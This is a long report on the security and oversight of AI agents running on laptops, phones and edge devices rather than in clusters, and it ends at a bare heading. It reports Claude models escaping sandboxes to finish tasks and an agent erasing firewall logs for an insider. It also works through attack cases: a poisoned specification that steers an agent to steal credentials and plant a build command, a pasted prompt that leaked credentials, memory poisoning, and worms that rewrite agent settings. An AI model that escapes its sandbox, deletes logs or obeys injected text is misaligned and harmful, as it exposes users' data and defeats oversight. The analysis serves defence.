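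Even with all three protections, a person holding the device can keep it offline so a ban never reaches it, or attack the running software through the device's ports. They can also leave the software alone and change what it measures, for instance by warming a temperature sensor or putting written instructions in front of a robot's camera. Attestation would still succeed because the device and its software are genuine, but it would not show where the device is or who has it.

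The operator should therefore limit what an attacker can gain by stealing one device. KubeEdge's threat model, published after the outside security audit that CNCF (2022) announced, sets the goal that an attacker who controls one edge node should not be able to harm the others. Meeting that goal requires a separate identity for every device and no shared passwords. If a device disappears and later comes back, reinstalling its software is safer than trusting a successful attestation.

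### Too little memory for a second kernel

Edge devices are often too small for the strongest sandboxes. K3s requires at least 512 MB of memory for a worker node and 2 GB for a server. In K3s' *Resource Profiling*, a worker on a Raspberry Pi 4 single-board computer used 268 MB before it ran any workload, and a server used at least 1.2 GB.

A gateway with 1 GB of memory would have roughly 750 MB left for its operating system, the agent and other software. Podala Narasimha's sample configuration allows the sandbox alone up to one gibibyte. A smaller microVM might fit, but it needs memory for a guest kernel, and some small processors lack the virtualisation features it requires. gVisor can run without those features, but its slowdown matters more on a machine with one or two processor cores.

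Many small devices will therefore run the agent in an ordinary container. A container with the usual limits on files, system calls and memory suits an agent that calls a few fixed tools. If the agent must run code it writes, that code is better run in a microVM on a larger machine in the building, with no connection to the equipment.

### When the agent controls machinery

An actuator is a part that acts on the physical world, such as a motor, valve or heater. File and network limits do little to make an actuator safe, because the agent needs access to it to do its job. A developer can undo a bad edit with Git, but can't restore a warehouse of thawed food or undo an injury from a robot arm.

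Nine government agencies from seven countries address this risk in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance covers machine learning in general, including language models and agents. According to the guidance, systems close to the machinery typically use simpler predictive models, while language models usually run in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the equipment.

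The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advise against letting AI control equipment without a human in the loop. That person has to be on site when the link is down.

For the warehouse, the guidance suggests that the agent recommend a temperature and a conventional controller check whether it is within a safe range. The controller should run separately from the agent, so that an attacker who takes over the agent cannot change the range. The agencies also want a way to return to traditional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

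This affects the choice of certificate lifetime. When the agent's certificate expires, the cooling should continue at a safe setting under the conventional controller. For other equipment, it may be safer to stop. If an actuator is wired directly to the gateway and does not check certificates, expiry does not end the agent's control, so the operator needs a separate timer or physical switch to do that.

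The agencies also recommend sending data out of the equipment's network to the AI system instead of giving the system permanent access to that network. This works well for an agent that predicts faults, but an agent that adjusts the cooling must also send commands back into the network. The company can allow only a few commands with fixed limits. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from machines and users.

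### How phones separate apps

Android gives each app its own Linux user account and private storage, and the kernel stops other apps from opening its files. Most local agents on laptops lack this separation between accounts. iOS also confines each app to its own storage and runs only code with an approved signature. On both systems, an app must ask the user before using the camera, microphone or contacts.

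An agent installed as an ordinary app has the same restrictions as any other app. It cannot read another app's messages just because the same person uses both. On iOS, it also cannot install a compiler and run any code the model writes, as a coding agent can on a laptop.

Phones meet three of the four conditions for a guarantee better than most laptops do. They have a technical boundary, apps cannot alter the mechanism that enforces it, and Apple or Google writes the main rules. Both companies also give outsiders some evidence, through services that let an app's server check that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app on a genuine device.

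### How phone agents cross app boundaries

An assistant that can only use its own files is not much help with a task that involves several apps. Google's AppFunctions let an Android app offer specific actions to agents, such as finding a photo or creating a calendar entry. Thurrott's *Google Outlines How AI Agents Will Interact with Android Apps* compares them to the Model Context Protocol. A request to Gemini, Google's assistant, works like this:

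1. The user asks Gemini for pictures of a cat from Samsung's Gallery app.
2. Gemini finds the function that Gallery offers and calls it.
3. Gallery runs the function on the phone and returns the photos.
4. Gemini shows them in its own window and keeps them in its context for follow-up requests.
5. The user can then ask Gemini to send them to a friend in a text message.

Photos have moved from Gallery through Gemini to a messaging app without any app breaking into another. Each app's permissions cover only its own part of this route. If a message or web page contains hidden instructions, Gemini could combine these permissions in ways the user never intended. The function Gemini calls runs on the phone, as InfoQ (2026) explains, but its output still leaves the phone if the model runs in the cloud.

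Many apps do not offer such functions, so Google is also developing a way for agents to operate an app through its screen. The developer utzcoz (2026) calls this framework ComputerControl and says it works with any app without modification. But the app's maker has no list of permitted actions that it could shorten to restrict an agent. An agent that can use a shopping app's screen may be able to reach its order history, saved addresses and payment button.

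With screen control, the app's server also cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, as with Git on Alice's laptop. When an agent presses the payment button, the genuine app sends the request from the genuine phone, so the server's check will probably succeed.

AppFunctions are safer than screen control because an app's developer can let the agent search without letting it delete or pay. For screen control, the operating system should limit the agent to the apps a task needs. It should also ask the user to confirm purchases, messages and deletions outside the agent's own interface, because the agent could press an ordinary confirmation button in the app.

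### What Google and Apple offered by late 2026

Google (2026) described both Android methods in February. The Gallery integration was available on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, and Gemini could already use AppFunctions for calendars, notes and tasks on devices from several manufacturers. heise online's *Gemini for Android becomes agentic* reports that Google was testing screen control as a beta on the Galaxy S26 and Pixel 10 and planned to expand it with Android 17.

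In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant. It can search the user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and carry out actions in several apps. It was released on iPhones with iOS 27 on 14 September, still in beta, according to iGeeksBlog's *Siri AI is finally here in iOS 27*.

Both companies give their own assistants access that ordinary apps do not get. Android Authority notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly work with apps through browsers and integrations, and lack Google's access to the operating system. Android's accessibility services, designed for people with disabilities, can read the screen and press buttons in other apps once the user allows it. An outside agent could use these services, but the permission would give it far broader access than a single AppFunction does.

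Apple's plans for the European Union show how hard it is to give third-party assistants access to private data and other apps. Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* reports that Apple listed Macs, watches and its headset as the devices that would get Siri AI in the EU, leaving out iPhones and iPads. Apple objected that regulators' reading of EU competition law would force it to let any assistant read private data and control other apps without essential protections. It proposed an intermediary for third-party assistants called Trusted System Agent.

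Apple has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, but the security concern is real because an assistant with that access could undo much of the separation between apps. The concern also applies to Siri AI, which reads messages and emails that may come from strangers. An attacker who misleads it does not need to break any app's sandbox.

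## How the threat model changes

A threat model identifies what to protect, who might attack it and which parts of the system to trust. A cloud agent and a laptop agent can use the same AI model and the same kind of sandbox but still need different threat models, because their owners have different things to protect.

Anthropic has agent products that run in the cloud and on users' computers. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The company has to protect its own infrastructure from that code and keep customers from reaching one another's data. The user's computer isn't at risk, because none of the code runs there. Most of the security work before launch was therefore conventional, such as configuring networks and logins between internal services. With Claude Code, the user is at risk and has to protect personal files, accounts and the home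 or office network from a program they chose to start.

### Ten threats in the cluster and on a laptop

Podala Narasimha sorts the threats to agents on Kubernetes into ten classes. Moving the agent to its user's machine makes some of them more serious, makes others less serious, and changes the form of a few.

| Threat | In a cluster | For a local agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Hidden instructions in a log or ticket redirect the agent | The instructions can be in any file, web page or email the agent reads | Grows |
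| Tool misuse | A legitimate tool receives harmful arguments | The main tool is a shell, which accepts almost any command | Different form |
| Confused deputy | Someone gets the agent to use rights that they lack themselves | A sole user usually has all the agent's rights already | Shrinks |
| Tool supply chain | A supplier alters an approved tool, or an attacker imitates one | Packages and plugins often come straight from public sites | Grows |
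| Code execution and escape | Generated code breaks out and reaches other workloads | It reaches the owner's files, and without a sandbox it has nothing to break out of | Different form |
| Data theft | Secrets or logs go to an attacker's server | More secrets are within reach, often with fewer limits on traffic | Grows |
| Memory poisoning | Injected text enters the agent's long-term memory | The memory is often in ordinary files that any program can change | Grows |
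| Runaway action | A loop keeps restarting or resizing a service | A loop mostly wastes one machine's time and its owner's money | Shrinks |
| Spoofing between agents | A rogue agent poses as a trusted one | There is often only one agent, or a few helpers that it started | Shrinks |
| Untraceable actions | Nobody can link an action to a request and an approval | The agent and its owner share an account, and the owner controls the log | Different form |

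Tool misuse is harder to block on a laptop, where the agent has a shell. In a cluster, a gateway can check the arguments passed to each narrow tool. A shell has many commands that can delete a folder, so a rule against one leaves the others available. Local sandboxes therefore mainly restrict what any command can reach.

Code can leave a sandbox without an attacker's help. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and says more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. An escape exposes one person's data on a laptop but may expose many customers' data in a cluster.

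Runaway actions also need no attacker, which is why Podala Narasimha considers them the most likely harm in practice. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a service when the fault is in a database the service depends on. The cluster limits the number of changes the agent can make and hands the incident to a person after repeated failures. On a laptop, the user can usually close the program. But if a local agent has a developer's login to the production cluster, it can do the same damage without going through the gateway that would have stopped it.

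The confused-deputy problem returns when several people share one local agent, for example through a group chat. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents, counting an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. In all four agents, a person who could message the agent could extract another person's data. In three of them, that person could also tamper with the log files, so an investigator could not rely on them afterwards.

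### A poisoned document in three settings

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a product specification that a supplier sends to Alice's company. Alice adds the document to her project and asks an agent to write code that implements it. The hidden instructions tell the agent to find her cloud credentials, send them and the project's files to an outside server, and add a harmful command to the project's build file. The table assumes that the model always follows these instructions.

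| What the attacker wants | Cluster pod | Laptop without a sandbox | Laptop microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's cloud credentials | Safe, because the pod has none | Lost | Safe, unless they are in the project folder |
| The project's files | Safe, because egress rules block the upload | Lost | Lost, unless Alice has turned on the network block |
| Code that runs later | Fails if a reviewer notices the change | Runs with Alice's access | Runs on the host if Alice builds the project there |

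The cluster column follows Podala Narasimha's design, in which the agent never holds credentials but can still propose the altered build file as a change for review. If the reviewer misses the extra command, nothing else is certain to catch it. Podala Narasimha accepts that review quality is the only control against subtly harmful proposals.

On the laptop without a sandbox, no technical control stops the attack. The product may ask Alice to approve the commands, but users approve most such requests. After stealing her credentials, the attacker can log in to the company's cloud from anywhere until someone revokes them, even if the laptop is switched off.

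The microVM column is based on Prasakis's SideKernel, where Alice has to turn on the network block before the agent reads the document. The block still leaves Claude's own address open, and the Cowork leak went through the same kind of approved address.

These outcomes fit a principle that Podala Narasimha takes from Simon Willison and from Meta, which calls its version the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent usually does serious harm only when one session combines three things: text from an untrusted source, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. Removing any one limits the damage. Alice's unprotected laptop has all three. The cluster removes the outside connection and most of the sensitive access. The microVM keeps the agent away from the rest of her files, but with the network on, the project itself is still exposed to all three.

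### When the user passes on the attacker's instructions

An attacker can also get the user to enter the malicious instructions. In a February 2026 exercise by Anthropic, an employee received an email that looked like an ordinary request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Claude leaked the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

Checks on user intent could not have helped, because they compare the agent's actions with the user's request, and here the two matched. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Splitting the work between a reader agent and a planner, as in the cluster design, would probably not have helped either, because the planner treats the user's request as its task.

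Limits on files and network traffic apply no matter who gives the instruction. Blocking either the credentials folder or the outside address would have stopped this leak, but blocking both is safer in case the credentials are also stored elsewhere or the destination is already on the allowlist.

The limits must also be enforced without asking the user to approve exceptions. An employee who trusts the email enough to run the prompt will probably also approve a request to open the address. The exercise used a single prompt, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed.

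The prompt remained a risk after the exercise. Staff shared it in Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added distinctive text to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Low failure rates and repeated exposure

Models resist most injections far better than that. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single attempts to attack an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded. The risk from one document is small, but it adds up because agents read many documents.

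Let p be the chance that one hostile text succeeds, and n the number of hostile texts that agents read. Each text fails with a chance of 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, which gives:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the result is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

| Hostile texts read | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.1% | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.01% |
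|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

One person's agent may never read 1,000 hostile texts, but a company with 5,000 laptops passes that number in a year if each laptop's agent reads just one. If the model is ten times more resistant, the risk over 1,000 texts falls from 63% to 9.5%, though attackers can cancel that gain by sending ten times as many texts.

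The formula assumes that every text has the same chance of success and that no outcome affects another, but real attacks don't meet these conditions. Agents that use the same model tend to have the same weaknesses, so one well-written prompt may work almost everywhere while another never works. Attackers also learn from their failures.

In the benchmark, adaptive attackers succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts, whereas the formula predicts 9.5%. The gap may be due to some test cases being much harder to attack than others, or to rounding, since a true rate of 0.05% per attempt would give about 5%. In either case, the risk after 100 attempts is at least 50 times the risk from one.

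A boundary reduces the loss when an attack succeeds. If the agent cannot reach Alice's credentials, an attacker who fools the model still cannot use it to steal them. Boundaries can also fail. A flaw in one tends to affect every run until somebody fixes it, as the empty-allowlist flaw in Anthropic's sandbox did. A model that resists attacks is still useful during that time.

### Supply-chain attacks on developer machines

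An attacker who tampers with a software package doesn't need to fool the model. Many of these attacks have spread through npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a worm (malicious software that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud that had compromised more than 500 packages. The worm searched for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services.

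According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), a later variant infected two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from code repositories that those employees could open. The company found no evidence that the attacker had accessed customer data, but the repositories also contained the certificates that prove its applications are genuine. OpenAI therefore had to replace the certificates, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI applications by 12 June.

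OpenAI was already introducing settings in stages that would have blocked the download, including a minimum age for new packages, but the two devices had not received them yet. OpenAI's account doesn't mention an agent, so the incident shows the danger to developers' machines in general.

npm has since removed one common way for malware to get in. Version 12 now runs a package's installation scripts only if the developer allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Less than a month later, *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) reported that a new version of the Shai-Hulud worm was instead using the configuration files of code editors and AI agents, so that it runs when a developer opens a project or starts an agent.

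The security company Tenable found similar behaviour in another variant. That version searches the home directory for the settings of coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and changes them so that the malware runs again in every session. Removing the infected package is not enough, because the altered settings remain.

These attacks continued through the autumn:

- **August 2026:** a worm called ChainDrop hit more than 400 packages with over two billion installations a month between them, as Muncaster reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). That figure measures how widely people use the packages, not how many machines the worm infected.
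- **September 2026:** Shai-Hulud was searching 469 locations for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).
- **October 2026:** the worm turned up in a version of the `tensorlake` package, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

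The cluster in Podala Narasimha's design accepts tool servers only from an internal registry and checks their signatures. Its sandboxes usually have no internet connection, so malicious code cannot download more malware or send out the data it finds. A laptop agent often installs packages directly from the public registry, sometimes while nobody is watching.

A sandbox can keep such a package away from the developer's credentials, and Claude Code's sandbox also stops commands from changing the agent's settings. If the developer installs the same package in an ordinary terminal, neither protection applies, and the malware can change the agent's settings and wait for the next session.

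General-purpose agents have their own supply chain because they can install skills, which are sets of instructions that may include programs. Pirch and colleagues cite VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

One advantage of local tools is that the user can read their code and stay on a known version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change it after the user has approved it. But checking the code doesn't make the tool's output safe. Anthropic gives the example of a trusted GitHub connector that passes a poisoned project description straight to the model.

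### Poisoned memory

An injection can outlast its task if it gets into the agent's memory, which includes saved notes, project instruction files and the working folders of scheduled agents. The agent then reloads the injection whenever it starts. Anthropic expects this threat to grow as agents keep more information between sessions.

Pirch and colleagues found that a malicious skill could write directly to the memory of three of the four agents they examined. The test did not apply to the fourth. They also warn that when an agent shortens its memory to save space, an injected instruction can survive in the summary and influence later tasks.

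The cluster design treats memory as a protected store. It records where each entry came from, and someone must review text from an untrusted tool before it becomes a long-term memory. Each agent has its own memory, and the operator can restore an earlier version of it after an attack.

A laptop owner can copy parts of this. Keeping instruction files in Git makes unexpected changes visible and reversible, and a sandbox can make those files read-only for the agent. Keeping a separate memory for each project stops a poisoned document in one from affecting the others. A microVM protects less against these attacks than against a kernel attack, because users often want the agent's notes and settings to carry over into each new machine.

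### Risks that local use removes

Running agents locally avoids some risks of the cloud. A cloud provider runs code for many customers on shared hardware, so a flaw in its isolation could expose them to one another, a risk that doesn't exist on a personal laptop. A provider's systems are also a more valuable target because they hold data from thousands of people, while an attacker who breaks into one laptop gets only one person's data.

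A fully local agent also avoids a risk that remains in the cluster design, because it sends nothing to a model provider. For medical records or a client's confidential papers, this may matter more than any control a laptop lacks.

Central isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

The benefits of running an agent locally depend on how the user sets it up, and a local agent that uses a hosted model loses much of the privacy. Not sharing a machine with other customers doesn't protect against a poisoned document, and a worm can infect thousands of separate laptops within days. Local use therefore protects best against the provider and its other customers. Protection against hostile files and packages depends on the sandbox, wherever the agent runs.

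### The owner as an adversary

Podala Narasimha's list of possible attackers includes an insider with few privileges who tries to gain more through the agent. The owner of an unmanaged laptop already has much more control than that insider, because they administer the machine that enforces the agent's limits.

This is no problem for someone who uses an agent on their own data, although they can still do damage through carelessness. Anthropic's definition of user misuse covers intentional harm, asking an agent to get around an annoying check, and running a destructive command without understanding it.

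Who controls the machine matters when the agent's limits protect someone else, such as an employer, a client or the model provider. An employee with a deadline may switch off the sandbox without meaning any harm, and a dishonest one could then edit the log. An owner can also replace the model or change its instructions, and anyone who holds an edge device can tamper with the hardware.

Tests of an agent's security usually leave out the case where the attacker owns the machine. Pirch and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker has no direct access to it. An agent could resist all 16 of their attacks and still give an employer no protection against the person who owns the laptop.

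A sandbox on a laptop restricts the agent but not the laptop's owner, so an organisation that cannot trust the owner has to keep its most sensitive data and most powerful credentials off the laptop. The local agent can then request actions from a server, which can check each request against rules the owner cannot change.

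## Governance that assumes central deployment

Most of the tools that governments and AI companies have for overseeing agents work through a company that runs the agent or its model. That company can keep logs, report failures and cut off access. When an agent runs on a personal machine, the company may see only part of what the agent does, and when the agent is fully local, there is no such company.

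Two 2024 papers made early cases for this kind of oversight. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues assessed three ways to learn where agents are in use and what they do: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued that cloud companies should keep records for regulators, check what customers do and act against those who break the rules. Chan and colleagues also considered agents that users run themselves, and what hardware and software suppliers could do about them.

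### Six oversight tools in three arrangements

| Tool | Cloud agent | Local agent with a hosted model | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account suspension by the provider | Covers the model and usually the agent's actions | Covers requests to the model, but local effects only in part | No provider to do either |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Can identify whoever rents the servers | Can identify a model provider that rents servers, but not its users | Nobody rents a server |
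| Mandatory logs | The operator holds them | The provider holds some and the user's machine holds the rest | All on the user's machine |
| Incident reports | The operator can notice and report | Someone at the machine has to notice local damage | Someone at the machine has to notice everything |
| Agent registry | The operator can enter every agent | Services can refuse unregistered agents | The same, but only when the agent uses a service |
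| Recall | The operator switches the agent off | The provider cuts off the model, but the program stays installed | Copies work until somebody removes them |

A local agent that uses a hosted model still depends on an outside company that can stop it. A fully local agent loses most of the protections in the table, although an employer that manages the machine can restore some of them.

### What a model provider can see and stop

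Suppose Alice asks her coding agent to free up space on her laptop. The agent lists her folders and sends the list to the model, which writes a script to delete old backups. The provider can check the list and the script, and refuse to continue if either looks dangerous. Once the script runs, the provider receives only what the agent sends back. If the script prints only "finished", the provider can't tell how many files it deleted.

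The provider may also not know what kind of program is sending a request, as Anthropic found with requests from Cowork. A provider that wanted stricter rules for agents with access to a whole disk would therefore need those agents to identify themselves.

Some local programs send usage data separately. Anthropic collects such data from Claude Code, so it knows how often users approve permission prompts. It describes some of this data as anonymised, and anonymised data can show habits across many users but is less useful for investigating one person's session.

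Suspending an account immediately cuts the agent off from its model. But the user may be able to open another account or switch to another provider or a local model, and any tasks the agent has scheduled will keep running.

A provider has more control over a model before releasing it, and can no longer withhold the model after publishing it for download. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great. It expected wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders strengthened critical systems and safeguards improved.

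This monitoring reduces the user's privacy, because the provider can look for misuse only if the user's files and commands pass through its servers.

### Who counts as a deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and on deployers (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A deployer is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. A separate clause exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal.

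The definition depends on who uses the agent and for what purpose. It does not mention where the agent runs.

| What Alice does | Who is the deployer |
|---|---|
| Plans a holiday with an agent on her own laptop | Nobody |
| Uses an agent in paid work for her own clients | Alice |
| Uses an agent that her employer supplies | Her employer |
| Secretly installs an agent and uses it for her employer's work | Unclear, because the definition doesn't settle whose authority she is acting under |

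The personal-use exclusion covers only deployers, so the company that supplied Alice's holiday agent may still have duties. The Act also excludes AI systems under free and open-source licences, unless someone supplies them as high-risk systems or they fall under its bans or transparency rules. If Alice plans her holiday with an ordinary open-source agent, there may be nobody with duties under the Act for that agent.

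Even for companies, the Act's duties on logs, human oversight and incident reports apply only to high-risk systems. These include certain safety-related AI in regulated products, and systems used for listed purposes such as ranking job applicants. An ordinary coding agent is in neither group, whether it runs in a data centre or on a laptop. Much of the apparent gap in the Act's coverage of local agents therefore applies to cloud agents too.

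### Logs, incidents and recall under the Act

Suppose a company buys a high-risk agent that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to keep those logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same limit on the deployer's duty to keep logs.

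The division of work therefore changes with the deployment:

- **In the cloud,** the vendor controls most of the logs and has to keep them.
- **With a local program and a hosted model,** the vendor keeps any logs on its own servers, and the employer keeps those on its laptops.
- **With a fully local agent,** the employer controls all the logs, so the provider may have none to keep.

An employer can meet this duty to keep logs without a cloud, but it could lose them if it wipes the laptop of an employee who leaves after two months. It should copy the logs to storage that neither the agent nor its user can change. If a private individual runs a fully local agent, the provider has no logs and the individual has no duty to keep any.

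Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing the incident. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. An open-source agent may have no provider that anyone can reach, in which case the deployer must follow the provider's reporting procedure, with the necessary changes.

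Deployers must also assign oversight to competent people and suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. An employer can do both on managed laptops. These duties require an identifiable responsible party, which is easier to arrange than central hosting.

The Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have. A provider of a hosted model can do this on its own servers. A provider of a fully local agent can publish a warning or an update, but it can't disable an offline copy. It can stop supplying new copies, which the Act calls withdrawal, but other people may keep sharing the program if it is open source.

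The Act's database of high-risk systems doesn't help to find individual agents either, because it lists systems rather than each copy running on someone's laptop.

#### When the high-risk rules begin

In July 2026, the European Union postponed these rules from their original date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those that count as high-risk because of product-safety law.

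A system already on the market by the relevant date can remain there without new obligations as long as its design stays the same. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. A cloud vendor usually replaces the old version for everyone, but a local copy can stay in use as long as its owner wants. An employer might still be running an exempt version of the recruitment agent years after the rules begin.

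In the meantime, employers that use any kind of agent must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendment weakened this duty, so employers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

#### Duties that depend on control

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made these changes, also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to its explanation of the ban, what is expected of a provider depends partly on how much control it keeps. A provider that runs its system through a website may be expected to track and report misuse. A provider that learns of misuse must take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on how it released the system, such as open source.

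Providers still need adequate safeguards before they release a system, even if they will have no control over it afterwards. The same approach would suit local agents. A law could require a sandbox that is on by default, or logs the owner can export, because a developer can build these in before release. Requiring continuous monitoring would make less sense when the developer never learns who runs its software.

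### Customer checks at cloud companies

According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, a rule the US government proposed on 29 January 2024 would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to keep records and to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must verify theirs. They would also have to tell the government when foreigners used their services to train large models that might help with cyberattacks.

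AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. More recent measures have used export controls instead. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes conditions for licences to export certain AI chips to China and Macau. The recipient must check its customers so that prohibited users can't get remote access. If it rents out computing power, it also may not transfer the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. That condition seems hard to reconcile with publishing a model for anyone to download.

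In November 2026, the US Commerce Department went further with a rule intended to stop companies from avoiding export limits by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

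These measures concern access to large amounts of computing power. They can affect which models people can train, and so which models later reach personal machines. They don't identify someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop, because that person isn't renting computing power.

Some people download a model but rent a server to run it because their own machine is too small. The cloud company then knows who is paying and roughly how much computing they use. Heim and colleagues argue that this information can help the company distinguish training from everyday use without reading the customer's data. But one person's agent uses very little computing compared with training a large model, so a check designed to find large-scale training would miss it.

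### Official guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give agents unrestricted access.

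Several recommendations assume that one organisation controls every agent:

| Recommendation | What happens on a laptop |
|---|---|
| Keep a trusted registry and refuse any agent or key not in it | Company services can refuse the agent, but it can still change local files |
| Regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running | The company first has to find them |
| Check every request at a central decision point | Local file edits don't pass through one, and an offline laptop can't reach it |
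| Make agents prove that they are running unmodified code | The proof is weak if the user can replace the software that produces it |
| Keep agents from writing to their own logs | A separate account or prompt copying to a server can achieve this |

Other recommendations need no central system. A person working alone can give an agent read-only access at first, expand it gradually and make sure every change is reversible. The agencies also advise that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. On an unmanaged laptop the operator is also the user, so this guards against the agent's poor judgement, but an impatient user can still allow too much.

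Central control has its own risks. In one of the agencies' examples, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates on company devices. An insider asks it to install an update everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider has no authority over those logs. An agent limited to one laptop could have erased only that laptop's records.

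The agencies also acknowledge that tools may work outside what an organisation monitors, and that an agent's logs can be so long and repetitive that important events are hard to find. An organisation that collects every laptop's logs would therefore still need a way to find those events.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST is working on agent standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released in February 2026, describes three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

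The initiative aims to encourage adoption as well as security, and it doesn't itself require anyone to register an agent. A shared way for agents to identify themselves would still help with local use, because an online service could recognise an agent no matter who ran it. It would work best for honest users, since an attacker could leave out the identifier and let the agent pass for a person.

### How capable a local model can be

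Oversight through hosted models matters most if the strongest models stay on their makers' servers. Today they do, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind. Holding back a hosted model therefore gives defenders perhaps less than a year to prepare before a similar model is available without a provider's supervision.

Most people could not run the best open-weight models on a laptop even then. A model's weights have to fit in memory to run at a useful speed, and the space they take up is easy to estimate:

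memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, and users can compress it to about 4 bits with some loss of quality.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB |
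| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Long's 8 GB graphics card could hold the smallest of these models in compressed form. A laptop with plenty of memory could run the 30-billion-parameter model, but the largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more and need a server. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the space they take up.

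How long someone must wait to use a capability without a provider therefore depends on their hardware. A company or criminal group that can afford a server may wait only months, while someone with an ordinary laptop has to wait until a much smaller model can do the same work.

An agent running a less capable model can still do harm, because deleting a project or uploading a password file takes little skill if the agent already has permission. The capability gap between hosted and local models matters more for harms that require expertise, such as finding new flaws in software.

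### Whether local agents escape oversight

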